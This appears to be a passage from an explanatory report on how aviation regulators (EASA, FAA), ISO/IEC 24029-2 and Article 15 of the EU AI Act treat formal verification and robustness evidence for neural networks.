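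### Proposed Issue 3 and the draft rules

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, in which a human may supervise remotely or not be present. It also covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog, summarises the opening chapters. According to this summary, EASA still does not regard the paper as definitive guidance. It accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims to limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. This is a reasonable argument against demanding a proof of everything, but it doesn't count against proving particular properties.

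EASA is also using the concept papers to develop formal rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the draft as a response to the EU AI Act. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking, names Issue 2 as the basis for the work. EASA told the aviation training publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules.

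EASA doesn't mention formal methods in its short announcements of Proposed Issue 3 and NPA 2025-07, so it's unclear from them whether EASA still thinks these methods only work locally. For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it looks for, including verification and validation, robustness testing and performance monitoring. It suggested that authorities ask how a company has verified a model's generalisation and robustness. A company could answer partly with a proof, but EASA did not mention proofs.

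### The FAA's route and the joint standard

The FAA works out what evidence it needs for particular applications rather than starting with a general list of objectives, and it leaves broader standards for later. It uses issue papers, which record a technical question about a specific project and how the FAA and the company will resolve it. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance follows the same incremental approach.

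A company can propose a proof to the FAA where one suits the application. But issue papers often contain confidential information, so other companies may not learn what the FAA accepted.

One modest first application is Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which uses a small network to advise the crew on cruising altitude. Collins secured agreement on a means of compliance at level D, where it doesn't have to produce evidence for low-level requirements, which a trained network doesn't have. The agreement shows that a neural network can have a route to approval, but level D does not depend on a formal proof, so the agreement isn't evidence that an authority has accepted one.

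Industry is also writing a common standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards body, began by publishing a list of concerns in 2021. The committee had planned to finish the standard in mid-2026. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of June workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, gives the end of 2026 instead. If authorities recognise the standard, companies will have a shared means of compliance instead of negotiating one for each project.

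The FAA has objected that the standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. This objection could help the case for formal verification, because a proof is evidence about the network itself, unlike records of how a team collected data and trained it. But tests also provide evidence about the finished network, so the FAA could get what it wants without asking for proofs.

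### Low assurance levels and first approvals

The first version of the joint standard covers only levels C and D. EASA anticipates restrictions on machine learning at levels A and B until it has more experience. It allows unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, only up to level D. EASA told Halldale that its draft rules limit how critical an AI system can be at first and don't allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation.

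These limits reduce the pressure to require proofs. Proofs are most useful for components whose failure could be catastrophic, and authorities currently keep neural networks out of those components. At levels C and D, a company can more easily rely on tests, monitoring and a crew that can ignore bad advice. However, the ban on learning in operation helps verification, because a proof about a fixed network stays valid throughout a flight.

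In March 2024, EASA still referred to the first approvals of machine-learning applications as future events. In its September 2026 conference paper, it describes AI that assists aircrew as being explored and names no approved product. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 systems before 2035. The first systems to go through approval are therefore likely to be Level 1 assistants, for which EASA has anticipated mostly test evidence.

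## What do ISO/IEC 24029-2 and Article 15 of the EU AI Act require?

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers only formal methods, whereas EASA treats them as one option among several. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a company only if the company adopts it or a customer or regulator requires it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets legally binding requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not name a method of proof. European standards bodies are now writing the technical detail.

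### Who wrote the standard and what it binds a user to

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national representatives. Their AI committee, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 24029-2 with JTC 21, the European committee that is also drafting the standards for the AI Act. The standard is for developers who have to assess a neural network's robustness.

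As in the first section, the developer models the network mathematically, states the requirement as a property and runs a verification tool.

In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. One requirement is that a stability criterion "shall define at least the domain value space and output value space" that it covers. In the terms used earlier, the developer has to state the input set X and the output set Y. The clause concerns only how to state the criterion, so a developer can meet it with the criterion that a single picture keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 1/255, whether the tool proves this or finds a counterexample.

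The clauses on stability set no pass threshold either. A stability property can state that the output varies by less than some amount, but the developer chooses the amount. The property can also be open-ended, in which case the goal is to find the largest set of inputs over which the output is stable. Following the standard therefore means that a company has assessed robustness in a recognised way, but not that its network is robust enough for any particular use.

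### Four kinds of property

ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers four kinds of property:

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the inputs vary over a set? | Does a picture of a car keep its label after any rotation of up to 5 degrees? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary when the inputs change? | How far does a bearing's estimated life move when a sensor drifts by 1%? |
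| Relevance | Which inputs influence the output most? | Does the estimate depend more on vibration than on room temperature? |
| Reachability | Can a system that the network controls get into a given set of states? | Can an aircraft that follows the network's advice hit another? |

The two-neuron network from the first section shows the difference between stability and sensitivity. Its output stays at 1 for every x above 1, so it is stable there. Between 0 and 1 the output moves exactly as far as x does. Neither behaviour is good in itself, since a network that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable and useless. ISO/IEC therefore recommend stability properties for domains where the right answer is known to stay similar. (EASA uses "stability" more narrowly.)

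According to a note on the definition of sensitivity, a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when its input changes in an informative way. This looks like a slip, because the definition implies the opposite.

The standard lists several kinds of method. Solvers, such as Reluplex, search for an input that violates the property. Abstract interpretation follows ranges of values through the network, much like the fast bounding method in the first section. Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach, and the standard treats predictable and unpredictable environments separately. Model checking explores a system's possible states.

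Developers can use these methods throughout a network's life. During design, they can identify the features the network recognises and check how well it separates different classes. During verification, they can cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of disturbances. The guidance on deployment deals with changes in arithmetic and in the order of calculations, which EASA's objective IMP-06 also addresses. During operation, developers can check whether the network's robustness has changed.

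### Proof and statistics

ISO/IEC argue that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis. They call formal methods complementary to other methods and don't suggest replacing tests.

They also acknowledge that formal methods can scale badly and that a local guarantee doesn't extend to other samples in the dataset. The standard describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network, but that is true only in the sense that a developer can try them on any network. Some attempts run out of time before producing a result, as happens in VNN-COMP.

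ISO/IEC (2025) have since circulated a draft companion, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods. It describes these methods as able to explore the input space more widely than formal ones, but not sound. They also need less preparation, because a proof requires a detailed specification of how the network should respond, which testers can leave implicit in their data. For example, someone testing a pedestrian detector can collect labelled pictures without defining a pedestrian.

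The draft is more cautious about reachability. A network that controls a machine produces a sequence of outputs, and a statistical method can miss the few sequences that end badly. It is also hard to estimate how likely the missed ones are. In their work on ACAS Xu, for example, Bak and Tran found collisions of a kind that random simulation had missed.

The companion draft tells the user to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it, but it doesn't specify a number either. A network counts as robust for the property being tested if its failure rate is below the threshold. If a network fails 3% of its robustness tests, a company that had set its threshold at 5% would call it robust, and one that had set it at 1% would not.

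### Why the right property can be harder to write than to prove

ISO/IEC 24029-2 contrasts collision avoidance with settings in which individual inputs have no meaning of their own. The brightness of one pixel, for example, means almost nothing without the pixels around it. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can write a global property by giving a range for each input, and an intruder could really be at any distance in the range given.

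A strip of three pixels, with 1 for bright sky and 0 for a dark aircraft, shows the difficulty. The aircraft can occupy any one of the pixels, which gives the pictures (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). If an engineer describes these pictures by giving a range for each pixel, every range must run from 0 to 1. But those ranges also include (1, 1, 1), which is empty sky. A network that satisfied the property "report an aircraft for every picture in this set" would therefore have to report one when there was none.

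The engineer can list the three pictures in the three-pixel example, but in real camera images the aircraft vary in size, shape, angle and lighting, and the background varies too. An exact description of every picture that contains an aircraft would be a perfect aircraft detector, which would make the network unnecessary.

ISO/IEC describes inputs by measurable attributes. Its example for a system that captures faces includes a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a condition that more than 70% of the face is visible. A tool can use the size condition directly. To use the visibility condition, somebody has to define which pixels belong to a face, which is the original problem again.

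Attributes work better for describing changes to an existing picture. Suppose three pixels all have brightness 0.5, and the light can change by up to 20%. The three values move together, so the pictures run from (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). If each pixel could vary separately within the same range, the set would also include (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), which an even change in light never produces. The engineer can avoid these cases by using one number for the light instead of three for the pixels. The property is now meaningful but local again, because it starts from one picture.

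When a network's inputs have physical meaning, engineers can write a global property, but they may choose the wrong one. Almost all the counterexamples in the 2017 ACAS Xu study came from a badly chosen property. ISO/IEC note that a stability criterion depends on already knowing the expected output, and no verification tool provides that knowledge.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop these systems so that they achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. It does not specify what level is appropriate or how to demonstrate it.

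Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies. This language suits testing better than proof, though a benchmark could well report how many robustness certificates a tool obtained.

Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't cover robustness, so it doesn't require a provider who has proved robustness within some distance ε to declare that result.

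The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises paragraph 4 as resilience to errors, inconsistencies and faults. A backup system could provide this resilience even without any proof about the network.

Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

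A robustness certificate addresses one item on that list, adversarial examples, and only for small changes around the inputs it covers. It wouldn't reveal a poisoned network that gives wrong outputs whenever a particular sticker appears, because an image with the sticker can differ greatly from every image in the proof. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from extracting training data.

Article 15 also classifies adversarial examples differently from researchers, who treat them as the central problem of robustness. The article deals with them under cybersecurity, so a formal proof about them belongs under the cybersecurity standard, not the robustness one. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to bridge such gaps between legal terms and machine-learning research.

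### Could the state of the art make proof necessary?

The EU AI Act doesn't name a verification method, but it could still require one indirectly. Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet their requirements in light of their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Arguably, what counts as appropriate should therefore become stricter as tools improve. If a free tool can check a small network with five physical inputs in seconds, a provider who didn't run it would struggle to explain why after an accident. An ISO/IEC standard on formal methods supports this argument because it is better evidence of general acknowledgement than a research paper.

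A provider could counter that ISO/IEC themselves describe formal verification of neural networks as fairly recent and still under active investigation. The error counts from VNN-COMP support that description. The words "where appropriate" also allow a provider to choose other measures, such as adversarial testing or a monitor that rejects suspicious inputs.

The reply is convincing for image classifiers and other large networks, for which a proof is often infeasible or covers too small a range of inputs to show much. It is weaker for small networks with physical inputs and clear requirements. Even for these, Article 15 more plausibly requires a provider to justify its choice of evidence than to produce a proof.

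### How harmonised standards fill in the details

The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft and puts it out for public comment. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and may cite it in the EU's Official Journal.

After that, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, public authorities must then show that the system does not conform. If a harmonised standard accepted a formal proof as evidence, a provider could rely on that proof without first having to argue that it is acceptable.

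The Commission prefers to build on international standards, but only where they match the Act. It asked for a new standard on quality management because the existing ISO/IEC standard's goals and definitions differed from the Act's. ISO/IEC 24029-2 would have a similar problem if CEN and CENELEC adopted it alone, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and the ISO/IEC standard lets the user choose that level.

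The standards most relevant here are at very different stages:

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft published for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

The standard in the first row shows that the procedure works. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable about three months after its adoption in July, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. However, it covers how a provider organises its work, not the robustness of a network.

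Accuracy and robustness were originally meant to share one standard, prEN 18229-2. The non-binding *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers readers to it. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), which Luxembourg's government published in July, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards body, now has separate projects for accuracy and robustness, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* pages give a start date for each but no draft. There is therefore no public text yet on whether formal methods will count as evidence of robustness.

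The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is further along. It supports Article 15(5) and defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A local robustness proof rules out such inputs around a given sample, but none of the draft's headings mentions formal methods. The part on verification covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria.

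The draft is also unlikely to make a proof mandatory, because two of its principles weigh against it. The draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and it lets a provider use other measures where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. A provider with a proof could probably present it alongside the adversarial tests.

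More detail may not resolve this, because these standards must cover systems from recruitment software to medical devices. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on what must stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. No single perturbation bound ε could suit all these systems. The paper proposes layers of standards that become more specific to the context. A narrow layer for small networks with physical inputs would be the natural place to require formal proof.

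### The postponed dates

*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. A robustness project that began in August 2026 has little chance of meeting that target.

The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. The first deadline falls 16 months after the start of the robustness project. If the standard is late, Article 15 will still apply, and providers will have to make their own case that their systems are robust enough.

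### Why aviation follows a different route

Article 15 does not apply directly to a neural network in an aircraft. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the EU's aviation safety regulation, (EU) 2018/1139. Article 2 exempts products covered by that section from most of the Act's provisions, including Article 15, so the sector's own rules govern them instead.

Article 108 amends the aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components. This duty falls on rule-makers, not avionics manufacturers. EASA's draft specifications, NPA 2025-07, are part of this process. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital omnibusförordning om AI* (2026), the Swedish text of the Digital Omnibus, also amends the aviation regulation, so companies should check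 the current wording before relying on these provisions.

An avionics manufacturer therefore can't expect EASA to approve a network because it meets prEN 18282 or a future robustness standard. Those standards give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but the manufacturer has to satisfy aviation law. EASA could borrow from them or from ISO/IEC 24029-2, and could ask for a proof where it considers one useful, but Article 15 doesn't oblige it to do either.
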